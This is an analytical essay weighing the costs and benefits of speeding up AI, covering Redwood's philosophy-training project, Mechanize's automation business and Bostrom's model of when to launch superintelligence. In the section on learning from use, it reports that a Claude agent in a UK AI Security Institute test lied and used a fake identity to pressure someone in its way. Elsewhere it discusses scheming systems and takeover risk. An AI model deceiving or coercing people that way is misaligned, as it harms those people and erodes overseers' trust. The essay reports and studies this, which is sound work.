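
1. Outsiders can easily make models better at conceptual reasoning.
2. Conceptual reasoning overlaps with the skills that advance AI.
3. Companies have already found all the easy ways to improve those skills.

If the first two claims are true, the outsiders seem to have found an easy way to advance AI, which contradicts the third. Supporters can avoid the contradiction by denying that the two sets of skills overlap, but the critic didn't think anyone can cleanly separate them.

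The team member answered with the example of a hypothetical speaker of Ainu, an indigenous language of Japan with few living speakers, who wants AI models to be able to debate ethics in Ainu. That skill overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English, which the speaker can't do much to improve because companies have already worked on it. But the speaker could make a model far better at debating in Ainu just by supplying the language.

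All three claims hold in this case, so they are logically consistent. A task can require both something the model already has and something it lacks. Supplying what it lacks is then an easy way to improve performance on the task, but may not help with anything else.

Whether philosophy is like Ainu is a separate question, but the team member had seen something similar in older models. Some Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 justified their choices in decision theory with lines such as "because 0>1, it's better to take action A", although the team member couldn't recall them making such bad mathematical errors elsewhere. They could presumably compare 0 and 1, but failed to do so when the subject was strange. A few examples might fix that without teaching them any new mathematics.

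That is probably the best evidence for easy and narrow gains, but those gains may be running out. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. The remaining weaknesses, such as failing to notice that an argument misses the point, look much more like failures of the general judgement the critic is worried about. As the team gets closer to teaching good judgement itself, its work becomes less like teaching Ainu.

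### Externalities against opportunity costs

The team member's other defence was that safety researchers worry too much about speeding up capabilities and too little about wasting their time. Companies already push so hard on general skills that outsiders can add very little. If a safety researcher spends a year making models better at AI research, the main loss is therefore a year that could have gone to something useful. The team member compared capabilities externalities with opportunity costs in a separate post.

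We can check this with figures that a commenter used against Conjecture. The commenter put safety researchers at 1% to 10% of the total and estimated that each month of acceleration loses ten months of safety research. Suppose one safety researcher spends a year on ordinary capabilities research.

1. If there are N AI researchers of equal productivity, one of them does 1/N of a year's progress, so capabilities arrive 1/N of a year sooner.
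2. Making up for that takes the whole safety field ten times as long, or 10/N of a year.
3. The field has between 0.01N and 0.1N people, so the harm equals 0.1 to 1 researcher-years of safety work.
4. The researcher has also failed to do one researcher-year of safety work.

So even when someone works full-time on capabilities, speeding them up does no more harm than neglecting safety. Christiano guesses that 10% more capabilities researchers would add only 3% to progress. Correcting for this reduces the harm from acceleration to between 0.03 and 0.3 researcher-years.

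A project with a tenth of the effect on capabilities would do at most 0.03 researcher-years of harm per year of work, so it would be justified if it were only 3% more valuable than the next best safety project. This is why the team member thinks the choice between projects should depend mostly on how much good they do.

The team member added that nearly every safety project has some unwanted side effect. Experiments on alignment training teach companies how training works, and AI agents that cheat less are easier to sell. The critic had conceded much of this in a footnote. Someone who objects to the Redwood project because of its side effects must therefore compare its harms and benefits with those of the alternatives.

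This is a good argument about the typical researcher, but the factor of ten is a guess that covers only research, and the critic also cares about treaties and laws. If losing a month amounts to losing a hundred months of safety work, the corrected harm from a year of capabilities research rises to between 0.3 and 3 researcher-years, which may exceed the waste.

An average can also hide a few very large effects. In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, Cameron D. (2026) disputes the idea that capabilities researchers have already thought of everything outsiders might suggest, arguing that some questions have so many plausible approaches and links to other fields that even a large group of specialists can miss one. Almost every outsider's idea may be worthless to companies, but the argument holds only if valuable ones are rare enough. Cameron D. adds that outsiders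 may find it easier to advance open models, which anyone can download and modify, than the leading companies' models.

The team member pointed out a more serious problem, which is that some skills would help an AI take over but are far from anything companies are trying to teach. Nobody else is working on these skills, so an outsider could accidentally advance them a lot. Work on popular skills makes less difference because others would develop them anyway, but a project that looks for neglected skills can't rely on that. The Redwood team therefore has to check its work for dangerous skills as well as general ones.

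The work also does less good if others would have made the same progress anyway, as people argued about RLHF. Cooper and colleagues found that scores on their index had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, with no sign of slowing, and loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year. If that happens through companies' ordinary training, the team can bring forward the skills LMCA measures by about a year at most. A year could be extremely valuable while AI is changing this fast, but the work should be judged by the benefit of having these skills early rather than slightly later.

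### Skill and trust

The team member thought that current models are aligned well enough for better skills to be useful now. Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was, mostly because of ordinary capabilities work. When misalignment stops a model from helping, fixing it may also look like capabilities work. For instance, if a model writes philosophy that sounds good but isn't, researchers may need to train it with graders that are harder to fool.

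The critic answered with a point about later systems. Once people want AI to help with alignment when the stakes are high, an AI will be a better safety researcher if they can trust it. Experiments can't easily confirm that a model is aligned, so people will need a lot of confidence in the methods they used to align it.

Greenblatt and Stastny don't really disagree. They mostly assume in their essay that the AI systems aren't scheming, while acknowledging that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. Their plan needs both skill and trust, so a rough estimate of its chance of success is

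P(success) = P(trustworthy) × P(skilled enough)

Suppose the chance of trustworthiness is 20% and the chance of skill is 50%, which gives a 10% chance of both. Raising skill to 60% would add two percentage points, while raising trustworthiness to 30% would add five. So if the critic is right that trustworthiness is scarcer, improving it does more good than improving skill by the same amount. But it also matters how hard each is to improve. If a small team could raise skill by ten points in a year and trustworthiness by only two, it would do twice as much good by working on skill.

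Multiplying the chances leaves out what happens when the system isn't trustworthy. Greater skill makes a scheming system more dangerous, and a model that reasons better about its own goals may be more likely to discover that they conflict with its developers'. In the example, the system is untrustworthy in at least 70% of cases. If the extra skill makes catastrophe just three percentage points more likely in those cases, that cancels the two-point gain. Dai's warning about unaligned strategists therefore applies to the whole programme.

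Similar reasoning applies to AI that helps people arrange a pause. The critic feared that training AI to lobby would benefit the companies, because they will have the best models and probably won't want a pause. The team member would instead train AI to judge whether there should be a pause, which should help whichever side is right. That is a better target, but it depends on companies releasing a model that honestly advises them to stop development.

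Better philosophy may also be valuable apart from its use in alignment research. One commenter argued that if there are moral truths and people's best guess about them is wrong, an AI aligned to that guess could make the future very bad, possibly worse than extinction. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. For anyone who agrees with the commenter, losing a few weeks matters much less than getting those answers before AI systems make irreversible decisions.

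### An experiment on how far the training spreads

The benchmark results so far give only indirect evidence, and they don't show how training a model only on philosophy would affect its AI research skills. More capable models generally do better at conceptual reasoning, as they did on many of the safety benchmarks in the last section, but that shows what happens when a company improves everything together. At several companies, the model that did best on many outside tests did not do best on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, so the skills differ somewhat. At Anthropic, for example, Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on the index.

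An experiment could measure that directly:

1. Make three copies of one model. Train the first on philosophical arguments, the second on AI research tasks and the third on ordinary text, spending the same amount of computing on each.
2. Test all three on conceptual questions about topics that were not in the training data, on new AI research tasks, and on skills that would help an AI to deceive people or seize power.
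3. Repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, because training may spread further in larger ones.
4. Give the philosophy training method to a separate team and ask it to improve AI research skills with the same method and new data.

The second step yields a number. If R is a copy's score on the AI research tasks, then

spread = (R of the philosophy copy − R of the ordinary copy) ÷ (R of the research copy − R of the ordinary copy)

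Suppose the ordinary copy scores 40, the philosophy copy 41 and the research copy 50. The spread is then 10%, so philosophy training advances AI research a tenth as much as training for it directly. The commenter under Conjecture's post had to guess roughly this quantity to estimate the harm from safety research. At 10%, the opportunity-cost argument holds by a wide margin unless losing time does far more harm than the commenter supposed. At 80%, the project would amount to capabilities research, even if its motive were better.

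The fourth step tests the critic's fear that companies will copy the method. The critic said they would change their mind if shown examples of narrow improvements with no general mechanism behind them. A low spread at every size, together with a failure in the fourth step, would be a strong example. A large gain in deception would count against the training even if the spread were zero.

The results could themselves speed up capabilities. If a paper showed that philosophy training generalizes widely, every company would learn a new way to improve its AI researchers. The critic wanted people who do such research to write down in advance how they will handle dangerous findings. For this experiment, they would need to agree, before training the first copy, on who may see the results.

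## Mechanize: automating work for the benefit of people alive today

The team at Redwood Research defended its philosophy project partly by arguing that it would barely speed up general capabilities. The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco startup, want to speed up these capabilities as much as possible. They hope AI will eventually do all paid work, and they expect this to make people alive today much healthier and richer.

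### What the company builds

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, former researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks progress in AI, announced Mechanize in April 2025. In *Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they gave its aim as "the full automation of the economy". They thought most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary jobs, and noted that workers worldwide earn around $60 trillion a year. Dyos (2025) reported a fierce online reaction in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Barnett accepts that people will lose jobs but thinks the extra wealth outweighs this, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025).

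Mechanize doesn't train models itself. It sells practice jobs, known as reinforcement learning environments, to the companies that do:

1. An AI agent gets a simulated work computer and a task, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug in unfamiliar code.
2. The agent tries to do the task on its own.
3. A grading system scores the result.
4. The AI company uses the score as the reward in training.

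Mechanize tells its task writers that every task must capture an important capability that the best current models lack. Faster capabilities progress is the company's product, whereas it was mostly a side effect in the earlier cases. One of its tests, from May 2026, gives an agent 24 hours to write, from scratch, a working emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions the test.

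Investors valued Mechanize at $500 million in April 2026. By August, Google was discussing paying about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Google's coding agents had fallen behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed news that Google had completed the deal. Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had moved to Google DeepMind, and Mechanize was likely to continue under a new chief executive.

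### Barnett's case for near-term effects

In January 2026 Barnett published an essay explaining why he thinks speeding up AI is right. He expects it to bring faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products to billions of people. Some readers had asked why he didn't weigh these benefits against effects over the next billion years. Barnett answers that nobody can predict those effects, since experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years. He adds that nobody would accept a ruinous war now based on a calculation that it would bring benefits in a billion years.

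People who think AI is different often rely on an argument by Nick Bostrom. If humanity survives, it could spread through space and eventually support far more than 10²³ lives, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk seems to matter more than saving several billion people by getting better technology sooner.

Barnett thinks this works for asteroids but not for AI. A large enough asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth for good, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and might settle space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive now but would not leave the universe empty. So he thinks we should compare the risk to those people with the benefits they could get from AI.

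Barnett takes into account the chance that AI kills everyone. He would accept a one-year delay in AI if it lowered that chance by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He therefore doesn't follow "good things are good" as a rule.

### The cost of delay in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrives. A delay of D years that lowers the chance of extinction by r then saves lives on balance if

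r × 8 billion > D × 62 million

Barnett's two examples give the results he says they should. The third row uses the invented rate from the medical chatbot example, in which each year of preparation lowers the risk by one point.

| Delay | Fall in extinction risk | Lives lost to the delay, at most | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 points | 62 million | 800 million |
| 10 years | 1 point | 620 million | 80 million |
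| 1 year | 1 point | 62 million | 80 million |

The break-even point is about 0.78 percentage points per year of delay. Barnett's first example is about thirteen times better than that, and his second is about eight times worse. People could agree with him about both examples and still disagree about a pause between them, where many real proposals probably fall.

Earlier sections counted each lost day of preparation as 219,000 expected deaths. If AI would also prevent 170,000 deaths for each day it arrives sooner, the net loss is only 49,000 lives per day. If a year of preparation lowers the risk by half a percentage point instead of one, each lost day causes about 110,000 expected deaths but prevents up to 170,000, so speeding up is better. In the inequality from the first section, C would then be negative.

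People who argued about RLHF put a lot of effort into working out how many days sooner it had made AI arrive, because they weighed those days against a separate benefit. By contrast, the benefits Barnett expects from Mechanize come from AI arriving sooner, so they grow with the number of days, just as the harm does. Whether Mechanize brings automation forward by an hour or a month affects how much good or harm it does, but not whether it does good or harm overall.

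The 62 million is an upper limit, because no AI will prevent every death from the day it arrives. Many people die in accidents and wars, or because they can't get medicines that have existed for decades. If AI prevented only a quarter of deaths, the break-even point would fall to about 0.19 percentage points a year. Barnett writes that a decade's delay would mean nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented. But at today's death rate, about 620 million people die in a decade from all causes. Counting lives also gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence avoids this problem by counting years of life.

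But Barnett's conclusion doesn't depend on these figures being exactly right. He thinks the chance that AI directly causes human extinction is very low, and that delay would hardly lower it. If he is right about both, even a modest number of cures would make delay a mistake.

### Whether the far future is too unpredictable to count

Philosophers call Barnett's problem *cluelessness*. In 2000 James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Hitler. Almost anything we do may change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. We can foresee only a tiny part of an action's consequences, which Lenman thought was a serious problem for theories that judge actions by all of them.

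In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, the possible unforeseen effects cancel out. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to a dictator's birth, but it is just as likely to prevent one, so you can go by the effects you can foresee. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Giving money for malaria nets saves children, for example, but it may also change the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad.

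Barnett's argument would work well if faster AI were a case of simple cluelessness. But people have given specific reasons why it might make the far future worse, such as leaving less time to work on alignment, and why it might make it better, such as reaching advanced AI before an engineered pandemic. Having reasons on both sides doesn't mean they cancel out. It may follow that nobody knows whether speeding up AI is good overall, which falls short of Barnett's conclusion that it is.

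Barnett could reply that people have to decide somehow, and there is decent evidence only for near-term effects. Relying on that evidence is a sensible way to make most decisions. He also asks his critics to show that a delay would permanently improve the far future, and not just postpone the day when AI systems are in charge. This seems fair, because someone who cites 10²³ lives in favour of a six-month pause should be able to explain what the pause would change.

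Extinction is an awkward case for Barnett, though, because it would very predictably leave the far future without people. He answers that AI systems would take our place. Some critics reply that these systems might not be conscious, and that a civilisation in which nobody feels anything has no value. Barnett thinks these critics assume without justification that only biological brains can have the special quality that matters. But to claim that replacement is no great loss in the long run, he has to predict what an AI civilisation would be like, which is harder than predicting the effects of a housing policy. His position would be easier to defend if he said only that nobody knows what it would be like.

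Barnett's claim about other policy fields is mostly right, but there are exceptions. American rules for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain limit the radiation people may receive from it over the next million years. Governments also count damage centuries from now when they estimate the cost of carbon emissions. In both cases, a physical model links today's decision to the later harm. These exceptions show that people will count distant effects when they can predict them. Barnett could accept that, since nobody has a comparable model of AI.

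### Near-term extinction and speculative cures

The main objection to Mechanize still applies if we ignore the far future, because AI might kill everyone within a decade or two. Barnett agrees that this near-term risk counts, so the disagreement is about how likely it is.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. Suppose half of takeovers would kill everyone, and a year's delay would prevent a quarter of them. The delay would then lower the risk of extinction by 10% × ½ × ¼, or 1.25 percentage points. This is above the break-even point even if AI would have ended death the moment it arrived. The half and the quarter are invented, but someone who roughly shares Christiano's view can reject Mechanize's work without appealing to future generations.

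The cures are also speculative. Barnett's best reply is that stories about AI catastrophe nearly always assume extraordinarily capable systems, which could also do extraordinary good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, has described AI killing everyone with molecular machines more sophisticated than living cells. Barnett points out that anyone with such machines could use them to cure ageing.

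This is a good answer to people who take the dangers seriously but dismiss the benefits as hype. But it shows only that both are possible, not that they are equally likely or would come equally soon. Curing people takes clinical trials, factories, clinics and the cooperation of many governments, while a hostile AI might need much less cooperation to do harm.

Barnett has made a similar point about medicine. A commenter proposed a form of differential development that would speed up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slow down the chatbots and agents that worry people. Barnett doubted that it would achieve much. He said more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed other industries, including one that could make liquid helium on a large scale. He expects general-purpose agents that can do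 many people's jobs to help more, since they can build those other industries too. He also thinks the same qualities make these agents both useful and dangerous, so developers can't remove the danger without losing some of the benefit.

If he is right, differential development is a weaker option than its supporters hope, at least for medicine. But the cures depend on a lot besides AI. If hospitals and factories are the bottleneck, and people can build them during a delay in AI development, a one-year delay would cause less than a year's worth of additional deaths.

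The MRI example also makes it hard to defend Mechanize with "good things are good". The direct effect of one of Mechanize's training environments is a model that is better at, say, finding bugs. Before that model can help cure a patient, an AI company has to train and sell it, a drug company has to use it well, regulators have to approve the result and somebody has to pay for it. The benefits depend on other people's responses at least as much as the harms do, so someone who discounts second-order harms because of that dependence should discount Barnett's benefits too.

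Critics found it especially reckless that Mechanize started with software engineering, since AI companies can use that skill to build better AI. If the better AI then writes software even faster, the result might be runaway progress. Barnett thinks this is unlikely, and values automated programming mainly because programmers earn a large share of office wages. He added that he would probably favour acceleration even if he expected runaway progress.

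Besiroglu and Erdil said on a podcast in 2025 that they didn't expect an AI able to do everything a remote worker does until 2040 or later. On that schedule, companies would have many years to benefit from partial automation before the most dangerous systems existed. But Besiroglu accepted that if AGI came by 2027, runaway progress would be quite likely. Many people at the leading AI companies expected AGI much sooner than Mechanize's founders did. If those people are right, the company's training environments would have less time to do good before they contributed to something dangerous.

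### Learning from use

Barnett also thinks faster development could be as safe as slower development, or safer. He argues that planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because millions of people used them and the problems they found were fixed in later versions, and that stopping work to think or testing only in laboratories did much less. He sees the same pattern in AI, since chatbots have become better at doing what users want and following their safety guidelines, and he thinks a pause would interrupt this progress.

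His history is broadly right, but it sometimes included pauses. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the plane for twenty months while engineers fixed it. They could fix it because the crashes had killed only the people on board. If AI systems kill or permanently disempower everyone, nobody will be able to correct the next version. Learning from use therefore works only if smaller failures come first and people respond to them in time.

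In response to this kind of worry, Barnett said that current models seem to behave well in the vast majority of conversations. He saw no evidence that they were only pretending, and thought the mere possibility of deception was a poor basis for policy. The evidence has changed since January. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, described earlier, a Claude agent lied and used a fake identity to pressure someone who was in its way. This makes deception more than a logical possibility, though it was not the long-term pretence Barnett had in mind. In his defence, people noticed this failure, nobody died, and developers can now study it, which is how he says technologies become safe.

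A commenter found a more basic problem with the argument. If people learn to handle a technology by living with it, they will find this harder when it changes very quickly. If companies release one new generation of models a year, users and researchers have twelve months to find its faults before the next one. With four generations a year they have three months, and each new model may have faults that the last one didn't. Learning from use is a good reason to release AI systems, but it seems to count against speeding up their development.

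Barnett also said he couldn't think of a case where a general policy of caution about something momentous had clearly proved right, and that Britain would not have done better to industrialise more slowly. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, is a fairly close case. Frances Kelsey, an official at the US drug regulator, kept asking for more evidence and never approved it, so the United States largely escaped. But that was caution about a single drug, and people also die when regulators delay good drugs. Barnett would prefer a presumption that people are free to innovate. This puts the burden of proof on the critics, the opposite of what Conjecture recommended.

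### The claim that automation is inevitable

The company also has a defence that doesn't depend on this arithmetic. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which will reach the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. On this view, people will invent much the same things in much the same order, whatever anyone decides now.

Part of Mechanize's evidence is that separate civilisations often invented the same things. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, although their societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Mechanize accepts that countries have restricted nuclear power, but says this was easy because they could burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. Mechanize argues that AI that replaces workers will likewise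 have no good substitute, because it will be far more productive than AI that only assists them. It concludes that somebody will build it, and that we can only choose whether to speed this up.

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* names this view after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, objects that the view lets people speed up a harmful technology and feel blameless. He also disputes the history, noting that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, even though handcarts would have spared them a lot of carrying. Solar and wind power could not compete with coal until governments and investors had supported them for years.

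The wheel is probably the weaker of these examples. It shows that a society can leave a useful invention unused for centuries, but the Aztecs had no neighbours who were profiting from carts, whereas a company that refuses to automate will have rivals that do. Renewable energy is a better answer to the point about substitutes, because people created a substitute that didn't exist before. Drago wants them to do the same with AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. He thinks this has to happen soon, while most people still earn enough to be valuable customers. He believes such AI could keep people competitive for a long time by exploiting the things that automated systems do badly. But Mechanize's business is finding and fixing those weaknesses, and people's advantage shrinks as the systems improve.

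In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit instead objected that humanity isn't very good at acting together yet but has been getting better at it, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. Past failures to stop a technology would then be a poor guide to what people can do later. Humanity may develop this ability, but perhaps not before the most important decisions about AI.

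Even if full automation is certain to happen eventually, it matters when it happens. Mechanize grants that barriers can delay a technology, and many of its critics want a delay. Barnett's argument also requires that people can change the date, because if cures would come on the same day without Mechanize, the company does no harm by speeding up AI but also saves no lives.

Drago finds it odd that a company would recruit people to bring about something inevitable. But the founders could, without contradiction, believe that automation is certain and still want it ten years earlier. In that case they are choosing when it happens, and they have to defend that choice by its consequences, as Barnett tries to do in his essay.

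## Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

Matthew Barnett named one delay he would accept and one he would refuse, but didn't say how to find the best length. Nick Bostrom tries to calculate it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He measures both the benefits of superintelligence and the danger of extinction in years of life, so he doesn't need a rule of thumb like "good things are good". He finds that people alive today should often accept a high risk of extinction in return for an early launch. This shocked some readers, because Bostrom did more than almost anyone to make human extinction a serious subject of study.

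### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Opponents of building superintelligence sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery for severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, and the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die in the meantime.

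The disease in this analogy is ordinary mortality. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he thinks that building it and not building it are both dangerous.

Bostrom calculates from a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On an *impersonal* view, people who might exist later count too, and extinction is terrible mainly because it would prevent all their lives. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for a later paper, which he says he may never write. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct by itself, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

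### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the question has only two options. Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400, and stays there. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

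(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general formula also allows for changes in how good life is. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after it. Launching is better than never launching if

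x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

If people gain only 20 years but life also becomes twice as good, the limit rises from 33% to 67%.

Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the share of people who die. One commenter pointed out that, under the formula, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and the commenter thought the first was even worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

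Bostrom answered that the formula shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. That is a fair answer about the 97%, but the same objection applies to his more complicated models, in which the best choice is often to launch at a risk of around 20%.

### When waiting stops paying

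Never launching is a poor alternative to compare with, since people could launch later, when it is safer. Let P be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and suppose that safety work reduces it at a rate r, so that P falls by r × P in a year. If we measure everything as a share of the 1,400-year prize, waiting another year has three effects:

1. The chance of a successful launch rises by r × P.
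2. People live through the year of waiting, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize, or m₁.
3. A fraction m₀ of people die during the year. Each of them loses a 1 − P chance of the prize, so the loss is m₀(1 − P).

Waiting therefore pays as long as

r × P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

Bostrom gets the same rule in an appendix by finding the launch date with the highest life expectancy. Solving for P gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

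P* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Starting from a risk of p₀, the risk takes (1/r) × ln(p₀/P*) years to fall that far.

If m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and the risk falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile only until the risk falls to about 19%. The best wait is about three months if the risk starts at 20% and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

The waits in the table below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column comes from the formula. The wait from a starting risk of 20% is 8.1 months instead of three because Bostrom's 10% is the total fall over a year, which is equivalent to a continuous rate of about 10.5%. This small difference more than doubles the wait because the starting risk is close to the stopping point.

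| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, people die while waiting for little added safety, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

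The stopping point doesn't depend on the starting risk. If risk falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year and a single advance cuts it from 50% to 40%, someone who follows the rule will launch about two years sooner, and the risk at launch will still be 19%. People who would have died in those two years benefit, but humanity is no more likely to survive the launch. This is much like Wei Dai's argument that solving a visible problem brings deployment forward. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) raised a similar worry that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

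Bostrom's death rate before launch is also too high for judging short delays. He assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year, which would mean 200 million deaths next year, whereas the actual figure is about 62 million. He chose 1/40 because it gives the right life expectancy. But most people alive today are fairly young, so their current death rate is much lower than their average rate over the rest of their lives, and the decision to wait one more year depends on the current rate. With 62 million deaths among 8 billion people, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen from 20% to about 6.5%, which takes about eleven years instead of Bostrom's three months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than eleven years, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but still many times longer than three months.

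By contrast, the 1,400-year life hardly affects the timing. A million-year life would only raise the stopping point from 19.4% to 20%. One commenter, who called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, wrongly thought that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in nearly every case.

### Impatience, better lives and the worst off

Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about years in the distant future, life after a launch may be better, and each extra year may be worth a little less than the one before. The next table shows what happens if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

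| Assumption added | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of years counts | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the year before it | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes a big difference because so much of the benefit is far in the future. At 3% a year, a life of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years now, compared with 18 for an ordinary life. If the choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe drops from 97% to 44%.

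A better life after launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. Once the benefit is large enough, the decision depends on the chance of getting it, which waiting can improve. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, launching is not justified at a risk above about 34%, however good the result would be.

Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view called *prioritarianism*. He thinks this favours an earlier launch, because the old and sick can't wait long and the poor and miserable have less to lose. The opposite follows if seventy years make a full life and later years add little, because the young then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that idea because he thinks people undervalue old age, which now brings illness and loneliness that superintelligence could prevent.

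This argument works only if the worst off get the cures. A commenter suggested that perhaps only billionaires would. If everyone shares the risk but only a tenth of people get the 1,400 years, average life expectancy is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years, and the limit for launching now or never is still 77%. The other nine tenths would face that danger without gaining any years. If one person in a hundred benefits, the limit falls to 25%. Bostrom says that some countries and people may gain more than others, but he leaves the question out of the paper. For a prioritarian, who benefits may matter more than the launch date.

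### Moving fast and then pausing

In the models so far, people could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom's more realistic version separates the years until AGI exists from any pause between then and full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years, and at 5% a year, the next five years cut what remains by less than a quarter.

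With these numbers, a short pause is usually best. Suppose AGI is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people should pause for 1.3 years once they have AGI. If they could also choose when AGI arrives, they should build it immediately and pause for the same 1.3 years, a policy Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

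The length of the pause comes almost directly from Bostrom's assumptions. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in his results, and those are the points at which he assumes safety work slows down. Researchers could plausibly learn most from the real system, and Paul Christiano used a similar idea to defend RLHF. But nobody knows whether the burst of safety progress would last one year or five, or happen at all.

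The advice to hurry also depends on the pause happening. The next table uses the scenario above and Bostrom's settings for discounting, quality and diminishing value. Each cell shows the risk at launch and the expected value for existing people, in the model's units.

| | Pause of 1.3 years | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| AGI immediately | 26% risk, value 15.9 | 50% risk, value 11.0 |
| AGI in five years | 20% risk, value 15.4 | 39% risk, value 12.9 |

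Hurrying is slightly better if the pause happens and much worse if it doesn't, so building AGI immediately is the better choice only if the chance of a pause is above about 78%. Researchers who speed up capabilities help with the hurrying Bostrom advises but have to trust someone else to carry out the pause. Dai made the same objection to people who work on capabilities and leave safety to others.

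Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions. But he also says it is unclear which company leads, and that the lead is a few months. A company that paused for 1.3 years would therefore fall behind unless its rivals paused too.

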